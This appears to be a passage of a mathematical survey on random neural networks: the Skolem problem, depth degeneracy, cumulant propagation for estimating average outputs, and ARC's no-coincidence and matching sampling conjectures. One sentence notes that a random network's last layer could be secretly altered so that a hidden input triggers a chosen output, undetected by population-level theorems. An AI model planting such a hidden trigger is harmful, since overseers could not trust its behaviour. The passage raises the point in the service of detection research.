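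Deciding this is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, which is to decide whether any term of a linear recurrence sequence equals 0, given the sequence's rule and starting values. In a linear recurrence sequence of order d, each term is a fixed linear combination of the d terms before it, as in the Fibonacci numbers, where uₙ₊₂ = uₙ₊₁ + uₙ.

We can encode any such sequence in an ergodic chain. We start with a chain that reaches its long-run distribution in one step from every state, then adjust the transition probabilities slightly so that the deviation from that distribution follows the recurrence while shrinking by a constant factor δ at each step. A suitable measure of the deviation after n steps is then proportional to δⁿuₙ, which is 0 exactly when uₙ is. A recurrence of order 5 needs only six states. The chain's distribution almost immediately becomes nearly independent of its starting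 state, so fast mixing doesn't make the exact question easier.

A single layer whose weights are the six-state chain's transition probabilities maps each distribution over states to the next. Adding a ReLU changes nothing, because probabilities are never negative. The chain's reachability problem is therefore also a reachability problem for an iterated network, so it is unknown whether reachability is decidable for iterated networks in which no unit ever switches off.

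Aghamov and colleagues prove that, for chains with at most four states, an algorithm can decide whether the distribution ever satisfies a given polynomial condition. For a single linear equation, such as "the probability of rain is exactly 50%", their theorem covers chains with up to five states. Allowing a tolerance also removes the difficulty in the hard case, because the probability is certain to come within 0.001 of its long-run value, and a mixing bound gives a time by which this happens.

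### Where the Skolem problem stands

The Skolem problem has been open for almost a century. Terence Tao calls this "faintly outrageous", because it means that we don't know how to decide the halting problem even for linear machines. Thoralf Skolem, Kurt Mahler and Christer Lech proved that the zeros of a linear recurrence sequence consist of finitely many regularly spaced families plus a finite set of exceptions. But no known proof shows how to compute the exceptions, so we don't know how long an algorithm must search for a zero before it can conclude that there is none.

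For sequences of rational numbers, mathematicians solved the Skolem Problem up to order 4 in the 1980s. *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences* (Bacik, 2025) extended this to all algebraic numbers, including complex ones. Order 5 was still open in July 2026, according to *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* and *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues). Bacik, Karimov and colleagues also give a specific sequence of order 6 for which they can't settle the question.

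Recent AI proofs don't seem to have changed this. The problem is not among the theoretical computer science titles in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the results an internal OpenAI model had produced by October. In November, *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (Hagihara, 2026) still described decidability as open.

Remainders might give an algorithm for deciding whether a sequence contains a zero. For example, the sequence 1 + 2ⁿ is never 0, because its remainders on division by 7 repeat as 2, 3, 5. Skolem conjectured that such a proof exists for every sequence whose characteristic polynomial has no repeated roots and which has no zeros, even when continued backwards. If so, an algorithm could search for a zero and for a suitable divisor in parallel. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear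 Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, 2026) shows that prime powers alone are not enough as divisors.

The backward condition matters because the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, … has no zero but contains multiples of every whole number, since the term before its first one would be 0. To handle such cases, the known algorithm relies on a version of Schanuel's conjecture for p-adic numbers, an alternative to the real numbers in which distance depends on divisibility by a prime p. As with Berarducci and Gallinaro's algorithm for real exponentials, the conjectures are needed only to guarantee that the search ends.

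The question about rain is harder still if 50% is the long-run value, because it becomes the Positivity problem of deciding whether every term of a sequence is at least 0. An algorithm for Positivity would also solve the Skolem problem, since a sequence uₙ of whole numbers has no zero exactly when uₙ² − 1 is never negative. Bacik and colleagues report that Positivity is decidable up to order 5, and that an algorithm for order 6 would require substantial new results about how closely fractions can approximate certain transcendental numbers.

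## Theorems on how width, depth and activation shape random networks

Most of the hardness proofs so far depend on specially designed weights or data. We can predict far more when the weights are random. Below, the inputs are fixed and the weights are independent Gaussian draws, as is usual before training. Probabilities and averages are over the weights.

### Why wide networks have Gaussian outputs

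Take a network with n units in each hidden layer, no biases, and weights with mean 0 and variance c/n. If zⱼ is the sum that unit j computes before the activation φ, then unit i of the next layer computes

zᵢ′ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(zⱼ).

With the current layer held fixed, this is a sum of independent Gaussians, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width. Its variance is c times the average of φ(zⱼ)² over the n units. For two inputs x and y, the covariance between the unit's two sums is c times the average of φ(zⱼ(x))·φ(zⱼ(y)).

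These averages depend on the random weights of earlier layers, so each sum follows a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. In a wide layer, the law of large numbers makes the averages nearly constant, so the mixture is almost a single Gaussian. Radford Neal showed this for one hidden layer in work published as a book in 1996, and two groups extended it to deep networks in 2018. In *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, Hanin (2022) proves a version that also covers the network's derivatives. At any fixed depth, the outputs for any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as the layers get wider. A random function whose outputs are jointly Gaussian for every finite set of inputs is a Gaussian process. It is completely described by its means, which are 0 here, and its covariances.

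### How two inputs become more alike

In the infinite-width limit, the covariances in one layer determine those in the next:

K′(x, y) = c · E[φ(u)φ(v)],

where u and v are Gaussians with the present layer's variances and covariance. For ReLU, c = 2 keeps the variances constant, because ReLU discards half of the average square. If we also scale the inputs so that the variances are 1, the covariance is simply the correlation ρ. Writing ρ as the cosine of an angle θ turns the recursion into a formula that appears in Jakub and Nica (2024), *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*:

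ρ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

Suppose two inputs have correlation 0, so they are at right angles. Then u and v are independent. After ReLU, each has average 1/√(2π), so their product averages 1/(2π), and the factor of 2 gives ρ′ = 1/π, or 0.318. Over the next four layers, the correlation rises to 0.494, 0.605, 0.681 and 0.736. After 100 layers it is about 0.996 and the angle is about 5 degrees, so the network gives nearly the same output for two inputs that were initially at right angles.

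This happens because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the activations for different inputs share a positive average, and each layer adds to this shared part. Jakub and Nica call the effect depth degeneracy. They also trained 45 architectures on three image datasets, ten times each, and found that those with a smaller predicted angle at initialisation tended to be less accurate after training. They trained for only one pass through the data, so longer training might narrow the gap.

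### Order and chaos

Whether nearby inputs merge or separate depends partly on the weight variance. If two inputs produce slightly different sums in one layer, the squared difference in the next layer is larger by a factor of about

χ = c · E[φ′(z)²],

where φ′ is the slope of the activation. When χ is below 1, the differences die out and the network is in the ordered regime. When χ is above 1, they grow and the network is in the chaotic regime.

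For tanh without biases, the boundary is at c = 1. Below it, the signals shrink towards 0, where tanh has slope 1, so χ approaches c. With c = 2.54, the variance stays at 1 and χ is about 1.18, so small squared differences grow by about 18% per layer.

ReLU's slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so χ = c/2 and the boundary is at c = 2. But multiplying all the weights in a bias-free ReLU network by a positive constant only rescales its outputs and leaves the angles unchanged. A larger c makes the signals and their differences grow together, and the angle still shrinks with depth, so changing the weight variance can't prevent depth degeneracy in these networks.

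Hanin explains that deep fully connected networks generally train well only near the boundary, unless they have additions such as skip connections. Away from it, signals or their differences tend to grow or shrink exponentially with depth. At the boundary, tanh signals shrink slowly, and *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) shows that they keep information about how the inputs differed. This is because tanh has no squared term in its Taylor series. With one, all inputs would end up at the same output.

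### When depth is comparable to width

The layers of a random network form a Markov chain, because each layer has fresh weights and depends on the earlier layers only through the one before it. In a ReLU network, the angle between two inputs is a Markov chain by itself. At infinite width the chain has no randomness left and follows the formula above. For small angles and wide but finite layers, Jakub and Nica derive the approximation

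ln sin²θ′ ≈ ln sin²θ − 2θ/(3π) − 2/n,

plus a random fluctuation with variance of about 8/n.

The term 2θ/(3π) is the infinite-width effect. Alone, it would make the angle shrink like 3π/ℓ after ℓ layers. This term gets smaller as the angle shrinks, while the 2/n term stays constant. The two are equal when θ = 3π/n, which takes roughly n layers to reach. After that, the angle shrinks exponentially, typically by a factor of e every n layers. For very deep networks, infinite-width theory therefore predicts the wrong form of decay, 1/ℓ instead of exponential.

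It also leaves out the differences between networks. Over n layers, the fluctuations give ln sin²θ a variance of about 8, so two networks with the same architecture can easily have final angles that differ by a factor of four. Jakub and Nica simulated 5,000 networks of width 256, and a statistical test could not distinguish the angles after 30 layers from their predicted distribution.

The outputs also become less Gaussian with depth. A standard measure of this is the fourth cumulant, which for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average fourth power minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and positive for distributions with heavier tails.

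For one input to a ReLU network with c = 2, we can calculate it exactly. Let s be a unit's variance once the previous layer is fixed. Each layer multiplies s by the average of 2·ReLU(g)² over n independent standard Gaussians g. This average has mean 1 and variance 5/n, so the expected value of s² grows by a factor of 1 + 5/n per layer. The fourth cumulant after ℓ layers is therefore

3 · [(1 + 5/n)^ℓ − 1].

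At width 100, this is 0.31 after two layers and 1.43 after eight. When ℓ is much smaller than n, it is about 15ℓ/n, so the ratio of depth to width matters more than width alone. Hanin proves similar results for tanh at the boundary and calls this ratio the effective depth. All the units in a layer share the same s, so they are uncorrelated but not independent. If one unit's value is unusually large, the others are probably large too.

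*Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (Nica and Ortmann, 2026) uses the fourth cumulant to correct the Gaussian approximation of a random network. For a network of fixed depth and width n, the correction reduces the error in the probability of any event from order 1/n to order 1/n². It works when depth is small compared with width. When depth is comparable to width, cumulants of every order matter, so correcting for finitely many of them is not enough.

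### Activations that keep outputs nearly independent

Depth can have the opposite effect with a different activation. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) determine which activations make a random network's outputs on different inputs nearly independent. They scale the inputs to equal length and set c = 1/E[φ(z)²], which keeps the variance at 1.

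Their proof writes the activation as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials: 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. These are uncorrelated with one another when z is a standard Gaussian, which turns the recursion into a power series:

ρ′ = p₀ + p₁ρ + p₂ρ² + p₃ρ³ + …

Each coefficient is the share of the activation's average square that comes from one polynomial, so the coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. The first is p₀ = E[φ(z)]² / E[φ(z)²].

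If the activation has a nonzero mean, p₀ is positive. Even uncorrelated inputs then become correlated, and the correlation settles at a positive value. If the mean is zero and the activation is nonlinear, p₀ is 0 and some of the weight falls on ρ² or higher powers. These powers are smaller than ρ when ρ is between 0 and 1, so the correlation shrinks at every layer. Negative correlations also shrink towards 0.

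Dunbar and Aaronson conclude that, when no input is a multiple of another, the correlations decay exponentially to 0 exactly when the activation is nonlinear and has mean zero under the standard Gaussian. Tanh qualifies because it is symmetric. ReLU has mean 1/√(2π), about 0.4, so it doesn't qualify, but it does if we subtract this constant from its output. The recursion gives these correlations for two inputs that start at 0.5:

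| Activation | Start | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.500 | 0.609 | 0.684 | 0.738 |
| Shifted ReLU | 0.500 | 0.426 | 0.356 | 0.291 |
| Tanh | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.446 | 0.420 |

Zero correlation implies independence only for exactly Gaussian outputs, and finite-width networks deviate from Gaussian by corrections of order 1/n that can grow with depth. Dunbar and Aaronson estimate that, for most activations, the width must grow exponentially with depth for the remaining dependence to become exponentially small in the depth. The dependence is therefore only polynomially small in the size of the network. The theorem also applies to a fixed set of inputs, not a set that grows with the width.

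### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Dunbar and Aaronson wanted networks that behave like random functions so they could restate a conjecture from the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture formalises the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

The original version concerns reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits and never send two inputs to the same output. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so the chance that none does is roughly e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10, that is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits, such as one that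 flips every bit, have the property for an obvious reason.

The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time algorithm V, which reads a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every C with property P, there is some π of polynomial length that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits C, there is no π that makes V accept.

The advice describes whatever structure makes P plausible, and it need not be a proof. For example, if a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest, P holds with probability about 1/e. V must therefore be able to accept such circuits, even though most of them do not satisfy P.

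If we replaced 99% by 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means that every unsatisfiable logic formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Most complexity theorists doubt this. ARC doubts it too, but thinks the 99% version is true. Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, reports that in experiments with small circuits, those with property P had obvious structure. That is weak evidence about large circuits, where structure could be much harder to find.

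To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every polynomial-time V fails one of the two conditions. A reader commenting on *A computational no-coincidence principle* argues that nobody could prove this, because a proof that some family of circuits has property P could itself serve as the advice. Neyman replies that this rules out only constructive refutations, and that one could still prove that each V misses some circuit without identifying the circuit. Any refutation would be a major theorem, because it would show that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, provided property P is as rare as expected. If NP = coNP, ordinary short proofs of property P can serve as the advice, and the conjecture is true under the same proviso.

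Jacob Hilton, another ARC researcher, says they would also have to abandon the conjecture if property P turned out not to be rare among random circuits.

The neural-network version seems to have this problem as printed. Dunbar and Aaronson take a random tanh network with n inputs and n outputs, and let P(C) be the property that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. There are also 2ⁿ possible patterns of output signs. By symmetry, each is equally likely to be missed, so the probability of P is the expected fraction of patterns that no input produces. If the inputs produced patterns independently, about 37% would be missed. V would then have to accept at least about 37% of random networks while rejecting 99% of them, which is impossible. Applying the condition to only half of the outputs would probably fix this, since there would then be far more inputs than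 patterns. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version is true.

### One network from the population

We can learn more about some properties of a single network than others from a theorem about a population of random networks. In a wide, shallow network, the angle between the activations for two inputs is almost the same for nearly every draw of the weights, because it averages over many units. But the output on a particular input and the average output over all inputs both vary from draw to draw, so we have to calculate them from the actual weights.

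A trained network is not a draw from this population. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to explain the structure that training adds, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. Even without training, someone could adjust the last layer of a random tanh network so that one secret input produces a chosen output. The theorem about near-independence would remain true of the population, but it would not show that this network had been altered.

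## Calculating a network's average output from its weights

Instead of sampling, we can start from the input distribution, which we know exactly, and use the weights to work out how each layer changes it. The exact distribution soon becomes too complicated to store, so practical methods track a summary of it through the network, such as the mean of every unit and the covariance of every pair of units.

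### Means and covariances

The weighted sums in each layer are easy to handle. If the layer's inputs have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the sums have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ, whatever the shape of the distribution. The activation is harder, because the average of ReLU(z) depends on the whole distribution of z. Covariance propagation gets around this by treating the sums as jointly Gaussian. If z has mean m and standard deviation s, then

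E[ReLU(z)] = m·Φ(m/s) + s·p(m/s),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and p is its density. A similar formula gives the average of ReLU(z)², and hence the variance. For two different units, a good approximation when their correlation is weak is

Cov(ReLU(zᵢ), ReLU(zⱼ)) ≈ P(zᵢ > 0) · P(zⱼ > 0) · Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ).

The method repeats these steps for every layer and returns the means of the last one.

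Take the network y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1). Each input is exactly Gaussian, so ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The sum inside the outer ReLU therefore has mean 2 × 0.399 − 1 = −0.202 and variance 0.682. If we treat it as Gaussian, the formula gives an average output of 0.238.

We can find the true average by splitting the inputs according to their signs. Inputs with exactly one positive coordinate contribute 0.083, those with two contribute 0.173, and those with none contribute nothing. The true average is therefore 0.256, and the estimate is about 7% too low. The error arises because the inner sum is not Gaussian. It equals −1 for a quarter of all inputs, never goes below that, and has a long upper tail. The method is exact for a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, because the only sums that go through an activation are exactly Gaussian.

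Some methods save computation by ignoring the covariances and treating the units as independent. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) shows that this can cause a large error. In its example, m hidden units all copy the same Gaussian input, and the output is the average of the copies. The output therefore equals the input and has variance 1, but the independence assumption gives a variance of 1/m. With m = 100 and a ReLU added at the end, the assumption leads to an estimated average of 0.040, while the true average is 0.399.

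They also give an example where covariance propagation gives the wrong answer. A hidden unit outputs 2 if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network outputs a large number α if the hidden unit exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The hidden unit never exceeds 3, so the true average is 0. But covariance propagation treats the hidden unit as a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, both 1, and that Gaussian exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time. With α = 1,000, the estimated average is about 23.

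For networks with smooth activations, Kuang and Lin prove a bound on the error from matching means and covariances. The bound holds for any fixed weights, trained or not, when the inputs vary little. If the inputs' standard deviation shrinks by a factor of 10, this error falls by a factor of about 10,000, while the error from replacing each layer by a linear approximation generally falls by a factor of only 100. The bound is useful for small measurement errors around a known input, but less useful for standard Gaussian inputs, which vary widely.

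### Cumulants and Hermite expansions

To do better, we need to describe how the sums differ from a Gaussian. We can do this with cumulants, which describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first cumulants are the means and the second are the covariances. All cumulants from the third onwards are 0 for a Gaussian, so nonzero values show how a distribution differs from one. For variables with mean 0, the third cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is the average of the product XYZ. The fourth is the average product of four variables, minus what that average would be for a Gaussian with the same covariances.

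Cumulants pass through weighted sums as easily as covariances do. If each sum is zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼ, its third cumulants are

κ(zₐ, z_b, z_c) = Σ WₐᵢW_bⱼW_cₖ κ(hᵢ, hⱼ, hₖ),

where the sum runs over all i, j and k.

For the activation, Wu and colleagues use the Hermite polynomials from the previous section, but centre and scale them separately for each unit. Let a₀ be the average of φ(z) when z is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, and let aₖ be the k-th derivative of a₀ with respect to m. Then

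φ(z) = a₀ + a₁s·He₁(t) + a₂s²·He₂(t)/2 + a₃s³·He₃(t)/6 + …,

where t = (z − m)/s and Heₖ is the Hermite polynomial of degree k. If we stop at some degree, we get the polynomial of that degree with the smallest average squared error under the Gaussian. For ReLU and a standard Gaussian, the best quadratic is 0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z².

If z is not Gaussian, we can average this series term by term. The first corrections are

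E[φ(z)] ≈ a₀ + a₃κ₃/6 + a₄κ₄/24 + a₆κ₃²/72,

where κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of z.

In the example above, the inner sum has κ₃ = 0.653 and a₃ is 0.139. The third cumulant therefore raises the estimate by 0.015, from 0.238 to 0.253, close to the true value of 0.256. The same approach works for probabilities if we replace the outer ReLU with a step function. The Gaussian estimate of the probability that y is positive is 0.403. Including the third cumulant lowers it to 0.333, and the true value is 0.341.

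Adding more terms does not always improve the estimate. Adding the fourth cumulant alone would bring the estimate of the average back down to 0.238. The κ₃² term has nearly the same size and the opposite sign, and including both gives 0.254. An algorithm therefore has to identify terms of similar size and include or omit them together.

Cumulant propagation carries this out for all the units of a layer at once. Wu and colleagues use a formula that expresses each cumulant of the activations as a sum over diagrams. A diagram takes one term from each unit's Hermite expansion and links the terms through cumulants of the sums. Diagrams that fall into unconnected pieces drop out. For the covariance of two units with jointly Gaussian sums, the diagrams give

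Cov(φ(zᵢ), φ(zⱼ)) = Σₖ aₖ(i)·aₖ(j)·Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)ᵏ / k!,

starting at k = 1. For ReLU, a₁ is the probability that the unit is on, so the first term is the approximation that covariance propagation uses.

### Corrections for repeated units

In a wide random network, two different units typically have a correlation of about 1/√n, so dropping the higher powers in the series causes little error in their covariance. The error is larger for a unit's variance, because a unit has a correlation of 1 with itself. For ReLU units with standard Gaussian sums, the first term gives 0.0250 at a correlation of 0.1, where the exact covariance is 0.0258. At a correlation of 1, it gives 0.25, while the exact variance is 0.341.

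This error does not average out in the next layer. The variance of a sum there is

Var(zᵢ) = Σⱼₖ WᵢⱼWᵢₖ Cov(hⱼ, hₖ).

The n terms with j = k all have positive coefficients of about 1/n, so their sum is of order 1. There are far more terms with j ≠ k, but they have random signs and small covariances, so they mostly cancel and their sum is only about 1/√n. So if every variance is 27% too low, the next layer's variances will also be roughly 27% too low, however wide the network is.

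The algorithm solves this by calculating the variances directly, from the average of φ(z)². At higher orders, it similarly expands φ², φ³ and so on whenever the same unit appears more than once in a cumulant. Wu and colleagues call the results power cumulants.

A further correction applies when K, the highest order the algorithm tracks, is odd. With K = 1 it tracks only means, but it still needs each sum's variance to calculate the average after ReLU. One extra number, the average variance across the layer, is enough because the weights are random, so Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ² Var(hⱼ) is close to the average variance times Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ². With K = 3, the extra number is the total of the fourth cumulants κ(hⱼ, hⱼ, hₖ, hₖ) over all j and k, because their coefficients, like Wᵢⱼ², are never negative.

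Without these corrections, the error stops shrinking as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues predicted this in their analysis and confirmed it in experiments. Kuang and Lin's exact formulas for covariances between different units matter much less in this setting, because they remove only an error that already shrinks with width.

### The two theorems

If we treat the units of a layer as independent, we can see why this method suits wide networks. The third cumulant of a weighted sum of the units is Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ³κ₃(hⱼ). Each term is of order n^(−3/2), and n such terms with random signs add up to about 1/n. The fourth cumulant has n positive coefficients of order 1/n², so it is also about 1/n. Covariance propagation leaves out both cumulants, so its error is about 1/n and its squared error about 1/n². Tracking cumulants up to order K generally gives a squared error of about 1/nᴷ.

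The cumulants of order K fill a table with nᴷ entries, and multiplying the table by the weights takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. Sampling instead needs about 1/ε² runs for a squared error of ε², and each run takes about n² operations.

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with n inputs, n outputs and n units in every hidden layer. The depth is fixed, the activations are polynomials, and the weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The tolerance ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

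- **Basic version:** an algorithm estimates every average output with a mean squared error of order ε², in time of order n²/ε². This matches sampling.
- **Factorised version:** if ε² is at most of order 1/n², an algorithm achieves the same accuracy in time of order n/ε². This is n times faster than sampling.

The first theorem promises only a tie because K must be a whole number. Ignoring constant factors, the costs for a network of width 1,000 are as follows:

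| Squared error | K | Sampling | Basic version | Factorised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 10¹² | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹² | 10⁹ |
| 10⁻¹² | 4 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹² |

At these tolerances, the basic version already needs far less compute than sampling. But if we need a squared error slightly below 10⁻⁶, we have to raise K to 3, which increases the basic version's compute to 10¹², about the same as sampling.

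The factorised version stores the largest table more compactly. For K = 3, a typical large contribution to κ(hᵢ, hⱼ, hₖ) is a product such as Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)·Cov(zᵢ, zₖ), in which two covariances share a unit. We can store such products as a few n × n matrices instead of n³ numbers. Multiplying by the weights changes these matrices but preserves the factorised form. In general, factorising reduces the table from nᴷ entries to about nᴷ⁻¹.

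Because the guarantee is only an average over the random weights, the theorems have no bearing on whether prBPP = prP. They also don't cover ReLU, although Wu and colleagues expect the proofs to extend to general activations and mostly use ReLU networks in their experiments. The constants depend on K and the depth, so the theorems don't guarantee anything at a particular width.

### Great depth and narrow width

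Unlike sampling, cumulant propagation gets worse with depth, since each layer starts from the previous layer's approximations and adds errors of its own. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error, measured relative to the variance of the output, is at most

c_K · (L/n)ᴷ,

where L is the number of hidden layers and c_K depends only on K. If the network is much wider than it is deep, each increase in K makes the error much smaller. If L is comparable to n, the bound no longer guarantees any improvement.

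Cumulant propagation has a related problem on narrow networks. If the width stays at 10, we can keep making sampling more accurate by taking more samples. With cumulant propagation, we can only increase K, which isn't guaranteed to bring the estimates closer to the truth. The two-input example shows how a higher-order term can make an estimate worse.

Nobody knows whether a method that avoids sampling can match it in either case. Wu and colleagues believe one can be found whose error does not grow with depth. In May 2026 ARC opened a contest for better algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, the company running the contest with ARC, says that the example networks have eight hidden layers of 256 units and that contestants may use any method, including sampling.

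### Half-spaces and other random products

Cumulant propagation is an example of what ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls a deduction–projection estimator. Such an estimator carries out one step of a computation exactly, simplifies the result to keep it manageable, and moves on to the next step.

ARC first used this approach to match sampling on the half-space problem, which is to estimate the probability that k given weighted sums of Gaussian inputs are all positive, or equivalently that every unit in a ReLU layer is on. Each unit has a function that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 otherwise. The algorithm multiplies these functions together one at a time, and after each multiplication it replaces the product with its best polynomial approximation of some low degree d.

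With two units and d = 1, we can do this by hand. If z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussian sums with correlation ρ, the best linear approximation to the first function is 1/2 + 0.399z₁. Multiplying it by the second function and averaging gives

1/4 + ρ/(2π).

The exact formula has arcsin(ρ) where the estimate has ρ. With ρ = 1/2, as in the earlier example with x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₃, the estimate is 0.330 and the true probability is 1/3. With random weights in many dimensions, the correlations are much smaller and the two formulas nearly agree.

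The algorithm uses the largest d for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², so it takes no longer than sampling. ARC reports that similar methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, at counting the solutions of random logic formulas with three variables per clause. The methods do less well on the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s, a quantity defined like the determinant but without the minus signs.

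All of these methods depend on the weights or clauses being random in a very symmetric way. ARC has no general solution for half-spaces whose weights are correlated Gaussians or come from training.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture that short explanations make it possible to match sampling on every network is called the matching sampling principle. Let M be an architecture with parameters θ. It takes two strings of random bits, a context c and an input x, and outputs a number. For a network that plays backgammon, for example, c could be a position and x the dice rolls that follow. ARC states the principle as follows:

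- For every architecture M, there is an estimator G such that
- for every choice of parameters θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that
- for every tolerance ε > 0, G meets three conditions when it receives θ, π, c and ε.

First, G's running time must be at most a constant multiple of the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. Second, its squared error, averaged over random contexts, must be at most ε² times the average variance of the output, which is the mean squared error of averaging 1/ε² samples. Third, G must be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

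The estimator has to work for all parameters, including ones an adversary chose. The explanation can depend on the parameters but not on the context.

ARC gives a simple example of an explanation using the circuit "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)", where each input is true with probability 1/2. If we treat the two brackets as independent, we estimate that the circuit is true with probability 1/16. An explanation could be that both brackets use x₂, and accounting for this gives the correct probability, 1/8.

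The other example is a circuit with 100 inputs, of which only the first ten affect the output. Its outputs on the 1,024 relevant combinations look random, and 49% of them are true. The explanation identifies which inputs matter, and the estimator checks the combinations. If it has time for only 512 of them, it counts each of the others as half true. Its expected squared error is then about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for 512 random samples. The improvement is small because the remaining combinations have no structure to exploit. This is why ARC's principle is limited to matching sampling, though ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

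The principle would also cover more sophisticated sampling methods. We can treat a sampling algorithm as the architecture M and its random numbers as the input x. Apart from some technicalities, the principle then implies that a mechanistic estimator can match the algorithm if it is unbiased.

### Watching the network train

ARC has another version of the principle, called "train and explain", because an explanation is useful only if someone can find it. A training algorithm T turns a random seed, which determines the initial weights and the choice of examples, into parameters. The claim is that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that takes the same seed, runs for at most a constant times as long as T, and produces a good enough explanation. The error is averaged over seeds as well as contexts. If T and E can use unlimited computation, this version reduces to the original principle.

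Training can make high-order cumulants important, which is why explanations are needed. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the problem to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The missing inductive step would update the explanation after each change to the weights.

ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights, and a second layer trained by gradient descent. The output also goes through an activation, so its average depends on the whole distribution of the final sum. Cumulant propagation isn't reliable here, because training can produce second-layer weights for which the low-order cumulants are not the largest.

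ARC writes the final sum as a combination of Hermite polynomials in the inputs. The explanation contains the coefficients, which ARC thinks an algorithm could learn alongside gradient descent. They fit within the length limit if 1/ε² is smaller than the number of hidden units. The cumulants of the final sum are infinite sums of products of these coefficients. An algorithm can approximate these sums by brute force if the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, but ARC had not found a fast enough method for less extreme widths when it described this work in 2025.

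### Time-limited programs

The principle also applies when M is a universal Turing machine. The parameters θ are then an arbitrary program, which ARC stops after a million steps. This time limit avoids the halting problem, since trying every input would in principle give the program's average output. But the estimator has to match sampling, which takes far less time.

This case is as hard as the whole principle, because a network of any architecture can be written as a program only a fixed amount longer than its parameters. One estimator for all time-limited programs would therefore work for every architecture.

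One variant gives the estimator no explanation and treats the program itself as the random context. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so a rough estimate is easy. But every program has nonzero probability, and the average error must go to 0 as ε does, so the estimator must eventually be accurate on every program. ARC thinks the estimator would probably have to search for structure on its own.

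### Objections and replies

The third condition is the weakest part of the principle, because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Without this condition, the principle would be trivially true because, as *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out, sampling meets the other two. Banning random numbers wouldn't rule out sampling, because the estimator could still generate test inputs from a short seed contained in the explanation.

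A 2026 overview by an Alignment Research Center researcher offers a working rule that a mechanistic estimator should never assume untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would use the observed outputs for those 100 inputs and keep its estimate of 0 for the rest, unless an explanation justified changing it. The estimator can still test randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't generalise from them.

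ARC replies that its researchers agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. That is reasonable for a research programme, but nobody can prove or refute a conjecture while one of its conditions is a matter of judgement. The contest has the same difficulty, because ARC awards the algorithmic contribution prizes at its own discretion and is most interested in mechanistic methods, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*.

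Another objection is that the explanation could contain the answer. In an earlier version of the principle, without contexts, π could have been the statement "the average output is 0.42". ARC added the random context to prevent this. With 100 bits of context there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, too many to list in an explanation about as long as θ. But if there are only a few contexts, a list would fit, and only the undefined third condition rules it out.

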